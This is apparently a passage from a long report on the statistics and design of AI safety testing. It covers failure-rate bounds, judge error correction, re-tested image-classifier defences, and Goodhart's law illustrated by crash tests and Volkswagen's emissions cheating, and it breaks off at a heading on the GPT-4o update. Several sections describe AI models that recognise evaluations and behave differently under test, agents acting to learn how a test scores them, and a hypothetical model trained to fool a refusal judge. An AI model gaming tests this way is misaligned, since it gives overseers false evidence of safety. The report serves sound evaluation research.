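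The advantage depends on the gap between a team's success rates on unsafe and acceptable models. A team that breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time provides less evidence in five exercises than the more discriminating team does in one. If a team breaks both equally often, its failure to break a model is no evidence that the model is acceptable. Companies that publish only how often attacks succeeded leave out the comparison between unsafe and acceptable models that readers need.

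Kaur invented these rates to illustrate the formula. To measure its own rates, a real team would have to attack one model known to be unsafe, such as one with its safeguards removed, and another known to be acceptable. Even if the team broke the unsafe model in all ten exercises, its true success rate could be as low as 74%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them. The measured rate would also be misleading if the model under test recognised the exercise and behaved better than usual.

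### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of one request. A safeguard that blocks one version will probably block its paraphrases too, so the paraphrases add little evidence. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed earlier red-teaming tests and found that most covered fewer than 100 distinct harmful behaviours.

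Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a modest ρ of 0.1, they would count as about 153 independent prompts. The bound would then rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%, and the company could no longer claim a rate below 1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering to get the final bound. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests a similar adjustment to the margin of error, which counts each family as a single observation if results within a family always agree.

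The problem can also be mild. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its 200 harmful queries for near-duplicates and counted 162 that were effectively unique. Its margins of error should therefore be about 11% wider than a calculation using all 200 queries gives.

Several answers to one prompt are related in the same way. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, for which the company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts. Anthropic reported that four prompts had at least one harmful answer but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer. Testing one answer per prompt is also unreliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, the verdict on a single answer differed from the majority verdict on 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts.

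### Prompts that differ from real use

The company can't use a clean result on one collection of prompts to limit the failure rate on another unless it has some reason to believe the two are alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions.

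This comparison covers only ordinary use. Benchmark prompts may be much closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. A failure rate measured before attackers discover and share a new method could also be far too low.

### Scorers that make mistakes

If the judge misses harmful answers, the measured failure rate is too low. Suppose a safeguard fails 1% of the time and the judge catches 80% of the failures. The measured rate is 0.8%, and the chance of passing the 299-prompt test rises from 5% to 9%. If the judge instead wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, a perfect safeguard fails the test 95% of the time.

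*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction. Applied to harmful answers, it is:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers it clears. If sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 98%, a measured rate of 3% harmful answers corresponds to a true rate of about 1.3%. The same judge should raise about ten false alarms on 520 harmless answers. If it flags none of the 520, correcting for these error rates gives a negative rate, which suggests that the judge's error rates on this test differ from those the tester assumed.

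Testers usually estimate those error rates from a sample of answers that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that if the sample differs from the answers in the test, the correction can introduce a bias that the paper's proposed checks would miss. Small scoring choices can also have large effects. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the model's answers shifted measured attack success by up to 30%. They also found that many existing scorers failed on simple cases, including answers in which the model first refuses and then helps.

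### What engineers concluded about life-critical software

Decades ago, aviation rules demanded failure rates too low for software engineers to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

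Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If someone starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for a certain time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that has handled 520 prompts without a failure has about an even chance of handling the next 520 without one.

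Companies may hope to reach lower failure rates by combining safeguards. If refusal training and a filter each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, a request in an unusual code could get past both the model's training and its filter.

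Aviation guidance required good development practices for software but no measured failure rate, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. British nuclear guidance had designers assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so they added separate protection.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, so more of the remaining doubt concerns the test equipment and the method of judging results. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit, since what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

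Researchers are looking for ways to estimate the risk of rare language model failures without waiting for them to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small set to the riskiest in a much larger one, for example from 1,000 prompts to 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from inside the model to identify partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and uses more computation on those.

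Such methods could move Kaur's boundary, which applies to independent prompts and ordinary counting. But the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test prompts, and the sampling method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

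## Image-classifier defences that failed when tested again

A large test set is of little use if the attacks in it are weak. This problem has been documented longest in research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. For years, most researchers in this field tested their own safeguards, which they call defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

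### Small changes to a picture

A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel an adversarial example, a copy whose pixels somebody has changed by amounts a person would hardly notice. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. A common rule lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary classifier that labels 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly but gets every picture wrong under attack within that limit.

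Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so testers attack each picture and count how many the classifier still labels correctly. An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attack is weak, so this count can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. Researchers who test their own defence with weak attacks therefore get better scores.

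### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They included every accepted defence that was claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, except two that offered mathematical proofs. They attacked each defence under the conditions its authors had chosen, including the size of the permitted change to the image, so that a success would contradict the published claim.

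Six defences failed completely and one failed partly. All seven had the same weakness. They disrupted the calculations that standard attacks depend on, so those attacks failed even though pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. One paper had dismissed a stronger test of its defence as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to run one, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Another team had combined its defence with adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered pictures, and reported 80% accuracy. The re-test gave 30%, worse than adversarial training achieved alone.

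The two defences that held up both relied on adversarial training. One had a claimed accuracy of only 16%, which Athalye and colleagues attribute to testing with a properly strong attack. A reader comparing claimed accuracies would have ranked it below several defences that later failed.

Only four of the nine teams had released their complete code. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testers, the researchers who retested the defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.

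### Thirteen defences with better tests

Researchers responded by running adaptive tests on their own defences, studying each defence and adjusting the attack to it. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defence papers that included an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

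Tramèr and colleagues examined whether these tests were good enough. They selected thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences, and say that they reported on every one they had selected. All thirteen were substantially weaker than claimed. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied when told of the results, and all twelve confirmed them. Because the defences were chosen for variety, the result does not give a failure rate for the whole literature.

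The re-testers needed only existing techniques, which the original authors had misapplied. Some had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had programmed their attack to optimise a goal that did not quite match fooling the defence, so even a perfect search could have failed to fool it. One team wrote its own version of a standard attack, left out a standard step, and did not define the attack in the paper. A test plan that names an attack without identifying the code would also leave the exact attack undefined.

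In one case, Tramèr and colleagues thought a defence's developers "seemed to have done everything right", and they expected the defence to survive. They still reduced one version's accuracy from 30% to 11% and another's from 55% to 37%. The main fault in the developers' own test was a poorly chosen formula for what the attack should maximise. Pre-registration would not have caught this, because the developers would have registered the flawed formula.

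### A standard test and a public leaderboard

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test meant to take the choice of attacks and settings away from the researchers proposing a defence. It runs four different attacks with the same settings on every model, and a picture counts as a failure if any of them succeeds. Single attacks can be badly misleading. On one model, the first attack alone left accuracy at 89%, while another reduced it to zero.

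Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, and 48 scored below their published figures. Thirteen scores fell by more than 10 percentage points, eight of them by more than 30, and one fell from 64% to zero. The remaining model scored within 0.03 points of its published figure, which came from a test that required far more computation. The scores of nine further models, whose answers involve some randomness, all fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

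Several authors did not reply or could not supply a model, so the sample may be missing some weak defences. Of the 49 scores, 36 fell by 10 points or less, or not at all. Most published figures were somewhat inflated and a minority were close to worthless, but readers could not tell which were which without an independent test.

Croce and colleagues (2020) then built RobustBench around AutoAttack. The maintainers fix the image sets and the permitted changes to the images, and they run the test themselves. Anyone who enters a defence must publish a paper about it and share the model. The maintainers may list a model they have not received, but they mark the score as unverified and can remove it later.

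Croce and colleagues also exclude three kinds of model from their leaderboard: those that give standard attacks no usable signal, those that involve randomness, and those that run a search on each picture before labelling it. They know of no standard test that works reliably on these models, and they preferred dependable scores to a competition open to every defence. As a result, a good defence of an excluded kind cannot be listed.

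A common test made real progress visible. Under AutoAttack, a model from the stronger of the two defences that survived in 2018 had a robust accuracy of 44%, and several newer defences scored lower despite claims that they beat it. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

### Why the maintainers still ask for adaptive tests

A published test gives developers something to optimise for. Tramèr and colleagues express this danger as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They tested four of the same defences as Croce and Hein, and completely broke two that Croce and Hein's AutoAttack only partly defeated.

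The RobustBench maintainers found a similar case themselves. One defence had a reported score of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5% and a simple adaptive test reduced to 7.4%. The maintainers added an automatic warning for the pattern that had made them suspicious, and they invite outsiders to submit adaptive tests of any entry. The leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score anyone has found.

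Even with a fixed test, scores are comparable only if everyone runs all of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of the four attacks on a quarter of the test images to save computing time. The paper disclosed this and tested every model the same way, but its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is almost as large as the 0.6-point gap between the top two CIFAR-10 entries.

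Adaptive tests take a lot of specialist time, and Croce and colleagues point out that they are "not standardized by definition". An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit them, and too few did.

A failure is also easier to verify than a pass. When an adaptive test breaks a defence, the testers can publish the altered images so that anyone can check that the classifier gets them wrong. They can also add the images to a regression suite. When the defence survives, readers have to judge how hard and how well the testers tried to break it.

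### Registering the tester instead of the attacks

A compromise is to let the testers choose their attacks but fix the test conditions. The plan would state the testers' access, budget, skill and stopping rule, as part B of the chemical-weapons filter plan partly does. Another team could then repeat the test under the same conditions, though not with the same attacks.

Athalye and colleagues recommend stating what the attacker knows, such as the model's design, weights and training data, and whether the attacker can query the model. They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, so a changed defence needs a new attack.

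The attacker's budget is more contentious. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power, because making attacks ten times slower doesn't make a defence more robust. But testers have to stop at some point. They can account for the objection by making the budget part of the claim, as the filter plan does. A company can also enlarge the budget by inviting the public to attack, as Anthropic has done.

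Testers could prove their skill by first breaking defences that are known to be weak. Results for AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench*, which measures how well language models attack published defences, suggest that if those defences are too simplified, the exercise may not separate strong testers from weak ones. Carlini and colleagues found that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4, had success rates of 75% and 79% on simplified teaching versions, but 13% and 30% on defences in their original research code.

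One reason Tramèr and colleagues gave for stopping work on the defence that had looked sound was that a longer search with more fresh starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. A plan's stopping rule could require a similar check before anyone declares a pass. That check would not be enough alone, because Croce and Hein found that a badly configured attack also stops improving after a few steps. The testers should try several different approaches too.

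Two equally qualified teams may still get different results, so the plan should specify in advance that the worse score counts, as it does on the leaderboard.

### Defences that come with a proof

Certified defences avoid some of this uncertainty. Their designers prove that, for certain pictures, no change within a stated limit can alter the label. The share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof is a floor under robust accuracy, while an attack gives a ceiling:

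proven accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Croce and Hein report a case in which the accuracy measured under attack is close to the proven minimum. A classifier of handwritten digits scored 96.38% against its authors' own attacks and 93.96% against AutoAttack, and its proven minimum was 93.32%. New attacks within the perturbation limit can therefore lower the score by at most another 0.64 points. A developer who applied the pass mark to the proven minimum would have a result that better attacks could not overturn.

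However, the proof covers only the changes it names, which may not include rotating the picture or shifting its colours. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes successful attacks on certified defences, which some people had assumed were safe from adaptive testing. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the guarantees typically cover only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice, and they take a lot of extra computing. On harder picture sets, the guaranteed minimum scores of certified methods have usually been well below the scores that uncertified defences achieve under attack.

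### The field in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. But progress on the main CIFAR-10 ranking seems to have slowed, and none of the 98 models collected for *VanillaBench* (2026) dates from after 2024. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider the problem of small changes to images largely unsolved and say that many evaluations still lack rigour. They argue that language models are even harder to test, because there is no agreed definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on what an attacker may type.

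Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the top entry, includes a small experiment in which people labelled the altered pictures that the model had got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled the rest correctly, their average accuracy was about 90%, so people would also fail a test with a pass mark of 100%.

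Old results are also becoming difficult to repeat. Carlini and colleagues found 211 varied defence papers with public code, but could get the code working for only 46 after a few hours' effort on each. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, so they do not blame the science. For others to repeat a safety test in five years, its developer would have to preserve a working copy of the whole set-up.

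Automation may change the choice between fixed and adaptive tests. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. Tramèr and Carlini later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench*, where the best combination of AI agents had broken 37% of the real defences by July 2025. Today's agents would probably do better. Other researchers are automating the search for flawed evaluations. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a tool that detected 11 of 12 known cases of one common flaw, though this was a small trial.

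If agents become good enough, a test plan could specify the agent, its instructions and its computing budget, and anyone with access to that agent could rerun the adaptive test. But a developer could practise against the agent beforehand, so the testers would need to keep some of their methods private or replace the agent regularly.

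## Teaching to the test: crash ratings, diesel emissions and AI models

Carmakers know the main crash and emissions tests in advance, down to the speed of the car and the shape of the barrier, and they design cars to pass them. In the United States, some of these cars protected drivers much better than the passengers beside them, and some diesels ran cleanly only in the laboratory.

### A crash test for one side of the car

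The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, rates vehicles as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a test in which only a quarter of a car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, as when a front corner strikes a tree. The barrier misses most of the structure that absorbs the force in other frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating in the early tests, and 40% were poor.

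IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to *Small overlap gap* (2016).

*Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) reports the institute's passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating on the passenger side. Three others would have earned an acceptable rating, two a marginal one, and the Toyota RAV4 a poor one. The crash pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door came open.

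A visual inspection would have missed some of these differences. With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides, but the Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 also gave way much further on the passenger side than on the driver side. IIHS thinks Subaru and Mazda probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver side only.

A small check suggests that the test itself had a large influence, although the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also stiffen the driver's side. The institute also crashed the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger side in an older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Carmakers sell many of the same models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the older test on that side. Nobody else ran the newer test, so carmakers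 had less reason to strengthen both sides against it.

IIHS started rating the passenger side in October 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, and none had a poor or marginal structure, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). The institute believes that some makers had acted on its 2016 warning, although midsize cars and small SUVs differ enough that the comparison is loose. Ford strengthened only the driver's side of its Escape for 2017, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018), and the 2018 model rated poor. By 2023, almost every vehicle the institute tested earned a good rating on both sides.

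### Diesels that recognised the laboratory

US regulators approved cars using laboratory tests, in which a car follows a set pattern of speeds on rollers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, identifies the cars and says the project award was about $69,000. The results below are for nitrogen oxide emissions and come from ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

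| Car | Emissions on five road routes | Emissions in California's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the US limit | Below the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Below the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | Not measured |

Some gap between road and laboratory emissions is normal. West Virginia University (2017) said its researchers would not have been surprised by a three- to fourfold difference. The Volkswagens' gap was far larger. The BMW met the limit on most routes, which showed that a diesel could do so outside the laboratory.

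At an October 2015 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, Christopher Grundler of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained how Volkswagens had passed emissions tests. Their software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. A car on test rollers can reach high speeds without anyone turning the wheel. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. In normal driving, it reduced them or switched them off. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 cars in the United States with such software, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit.

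After the road results were published in May 2014, Volkswagen gave California's regulators several plausible technical explanations, then recalled cars in December for a software repair. California allowed the recall but tested the repaired cars itself and found their emissions still high. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015, 16 months after the road results appeared.

The SUV makers had improved only what IIHS measured. Their ratings were still accurate for drivers, and anyone with a crash barrier could find the gap by running the published test on the passenger side. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested, so a clean laboratory result was no evidence of what the car emitted on the road. Other laboratories could have repeated the official test exactly and got the same wrong result, because the fixed pattern that made the test repeatable also made it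 easy to recognise.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers discuss such cases as examples of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper describes four ways this can happen. The safeguard examples here are invented.

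| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. | The best of 20 filters on one test usually scores lower on the next. |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones. | Refusing more requests makes a model safer up to a point, but a model that refuses nearly everything also withholds first aid for poisoning. |
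| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing what it is supposed to track. | A developer trains the model to open with an apology, which the judge counts as a refusal, and the harmful answer follows. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure. | A contractor whose fee depends on a pass builds a filter that blocks only the test's own phrasing. |

The simplest model of the regressional variant is M = G + noise, where M is the measured score and G is the true quality. If quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, a filter that scores ten points above the mean is expected to be only five points above the mean in true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this effect. But a tester can allow for it with ordinary statistics, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems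 with AI agents, calls it apparently the easiest variant to beat. The survey describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once a system moves outside the observed range.

Both car cases fit the adversarial variant, since the makers had their own aims and responded to the test, but they call for different remedies. IIHS could fix its problem by measuring more of the car and publishing exactly how. Publishing a second laboratory test would have done little to stop Volkswagen's cheating, because its engineers could have programmed the cars to recognise that test too.

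### Better scores without better safeguards

An AI developer can raise a model's safety score without making the model safer in situations the test doesn't cover. The crudest way is to let test items leak into the training data. Benchmarks are often public, so their questions can end up in the web text that models train on, and a model may then learn to refuse those particular sentences. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of company transparency in which no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data. Readers of a company's safety results therefore can't tell how much of a good score is due to the model having seen the questions in training.

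Tuning to a benchmark has a similar effect without any leak. Suppose a developer runs HarmBench after every training run and keeps the version with the best score. Part of the improvement will be luck, as in the regressional variant. The rest may be real but narrow, because the developer has repeatedly selected for progress on one style of request. A model could learn to refuse short, blunt requests in English reliably and remain weak in other languages or in long conversations. These weaknesses are harder to anticipate than those on the untested side of a car, because testers have no complete list of the ways people might ask a language model for something harmful.

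Scores can also rise because models become more capable in general. A multiple-choice safety test such as SafetyBench partly measures whether a model understands the question, so a model that reads better may score higher with no change to its safeguards. Similarly, on tests of truthfulness, a model that knows more facts makes fewer false statements even if it is just as willing to deceive. Ren and co-authors built the MASK benchmark to measure honesty separately from accuracy.

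The remedy for a filter is to compare results with the filter on and off, as in the filter plan, because the model's general ability is the same in both cases. The effect of refusal training is harder to isolate because the developer has to keep a version of the model from before that training, and the two versions may differ in other ways.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

Only a few years ago, researchers considered deliberate manipulation of a score a problem for the future. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training pushes an automatic score too far. It said its results probably did not cover adversarial effects, because its models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, but warned that later models might well be capable enough.

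Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Needham and co-authors discuss it in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this ability, built from records of current safety tests and of real use. The benchmark measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how easily models recognise each test. Anyone writing a test plan could use the second measurement to discard benchmarks that models identify easily.

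Li and colleagues also found that the measurements depend on choices that earlier researchers had treated as minor. The choice of model used to produce the records of real use accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results, enough to change the models' ranking. Prompts that drew a high score from one model could leave another close to guessing. A company could therefore make its model appear unaware of tests by choosing a prompt that works badly on it. A plan that checks for evaluation awareness should name several prompts in advance and draw its records from several models.

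A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. Volkswagen's software caused a false result because it recognised the test and also switched to another mode. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, says that AI models do both: they "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly" (quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues). It also concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that AI agents in a security test seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the test would score them.

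Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the emissions test, and investigators could look for that code. An AI model may learn during training to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. There may be no single line of code to find, and a company can therefore report a misleading pass in good faith.

The problem is most serious for safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusal training. A simple filter outside the model is unlikely to work differently during a test. But if the tester measures the filter and the model together, a model that refuses more during tests can hide a weak filter.

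### Secret, random and unannounced tests

A tester can guard against leakage and tuning by keeping the test items from the developer, but outsiders then can't rerun the test or judge whether its questions are sensible. Under the confidential review that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose, outsiders would at least get a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers covered. The tester could also publish a digital fingerprint of the items beforehand and release the items once the test is retired, so that others could repeat it, though years later.

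Held-out items can also lose their secrecy once they are used. If the tester sends them to a model on the company's servers, the company may have a copy from then on. Even items that stay secret do little to prevent evaluation awareness, because an unfamiliar question can still look like a test question.

Drawing test requests at random from a registered pool keeps more of the procedure public. A plan could register 10,000 requests and a rule that uses a public lottery number to select 628 of them after the company freezes its model. Anyone could check the selection. The company could still train on the whole pool, but learning to handle 10,000 varied requests is closer to real protection than memorising a few hundred.

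The drawback is that equally honest testers can get different results. Suppose a safeguard fails on 50 of the 10,000 requests, and the test allows up to two failures. The safeguard has about a 38% chance of passing on any one draw, so two draws would give different verdicts nearly half the time. The plan therefore has to specify in advance which draw counts.

After the Volkswagen case, US regulators turned to unannounced tests. EPA (2015) told manufacturers to expect extra testing under any driving conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". Existing regulations allowed this. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," Grundler said, according to Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*. Manufacturers therefore knew the range of possible conditions but not the specific tests.

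An AI tester could register the types of request, the scoring rule and the pass mark, then test the public product through ordinary customer accounts on dates the company doesn't know. Unless the range of test conditions is registered, a hostile tester could choose conditions that no safeguard would survive, and a friendly one could choose easy ones. For others to repeat the test, the company would have to keep a copy of the tested version, and the tester would have to publish what each account sent and received, or show any dangerous material to reviewers in confidence.

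A test does not need to be completely secret if the product cannot recognise it. IIHS publishes its passenger-side test, lets carmakers run it themselves and submit the video and data, and occasionally runs audit tests.

Checks on real use come closest to the method that exposed Volkswagen. European officials were already planning to add road tests to the approval process for new cars when ICCT (2014) reported measurements of 15 diesels over 97 trips, and the new procedure took effect from 2017. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent would be to review a sample of real conversations and count the harmful answers that got through. Nobody could repeat such a check exactly, since users ask different things each week, and privacy would prevent the company from publishing most of the material. The check would also come too late to block a release, but it could show that a claim the company is already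 making is false.

The tester also needs to know how large a gap between test and real use is normal. In a later report on older European diesels, ICCT set thresholds from expected engine behaviour and from tests of other vehicles, and treated emissions above them as signs of a prohibited device. Depending on the group of cars and the kind of test, 77% to 100% of the results were suspicious. A safeguard plan could similarly specify how far the failure rate in real use may exceed the test rate before the company has to withdraw its claim.

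### When teaching to the test is useful

Preparing for a test does no harm if the easiest way to pass is to make the product safer. Carmakers designed vehicles to do well in the IIHS test, and drivers benefited. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, the study behind the institute's 2023 announcement, found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure for acceptable vehicles was 11%, so the study found little further benefit from a good rating.

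The researchers adjusted for the vehicle's type and weight and the driver's age and sex, but good-rated cars may also be safer in other ways. On the other hand, the crash records did not separate the kind of collision used in the test from other frontal crashes, and IIHS expects the benefit to be much larger in the tested kind.

IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. To get this number, its researchers calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen. This method credits the tests with improvements that makers might have made anyway, and the institute was assessing its own programme. Even a much smaller number would be strong evidence against treating Goodhart's law as a reason not to set pass marks.

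In theory, a measure can also remain useful after it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancies between measure and goal are distributed, especially how common very large ones are. Strengthening a car's door pillar is unlikely to make the car far more dangerous in some other crash. AI developers know much less about what else changes when they train a model to score well on a safety test.

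Training against known attacks is still worthwhile, because real attackers copy methods that have worked before. But once a developer has trained a safeguard on those attacks, a perfect score on them is evidence only that the safeguard stops those attacks, so a test used to support a public claim needs attacks that were not used in training.

A test also needs replacing when nearly every product passes. In 2022, IIHS added a rear passenger dummy to its 40% overlap crash test, which it had run since 1995 and almost all new cars had been passing for years. Only two of the first 15 small SUVs earned a good rating and nine were rated poor, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*.

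## Testing again after every change: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and US medical devices

Carmakers usually keep a vehicle's structure for several years, so its crash rating stays accurate for a while. But OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Any of them could have weakened a safeguard that had already passed its test.

### How a regression suite works

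Software engineers handle frequent changes with a regression suite, a set of tests that a computer runs in full after every change. Each test pairs an input with the output the program should give. For a tax calculator, one test might require that an income of 50,000 produces a bill of 7,500. When a customer reports a bug, the engineer who fixes it adds a test that would catch it if it came back. The engineers hold back each change until every test passes.

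This works well for ordinary programs because they usually give the same output every time, and somebody can say which output is correct. Language models are harder to test this way. Developers usually run them with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose a suite contains 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of answering each one harmfully. Even an unchanged model then has a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. A developer who required zero harmful answers would block most harmless updates, so developers have to compare failure rates before and after the change, which takes many more answers.

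Most requests also have many acceptable answers. Two good replies to someone thinking of leaving a job may not share a single sentence, so the test suite needs a judge to score them. If the developer updates the judge, the scores can change even if the model has not.

The effects of a change are also hard to trace. A programmer who edits a tax formula can look up which parts of the program use it. A language model uses many of the same internal numbers to produce very different answers, so training it to be friendlier could also change how it responds to someone describing a delusion. The developer can't be sure which stored tests a round of training will affect, or whether any of them covers the behaviour that changes.

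### The GPT-4o update

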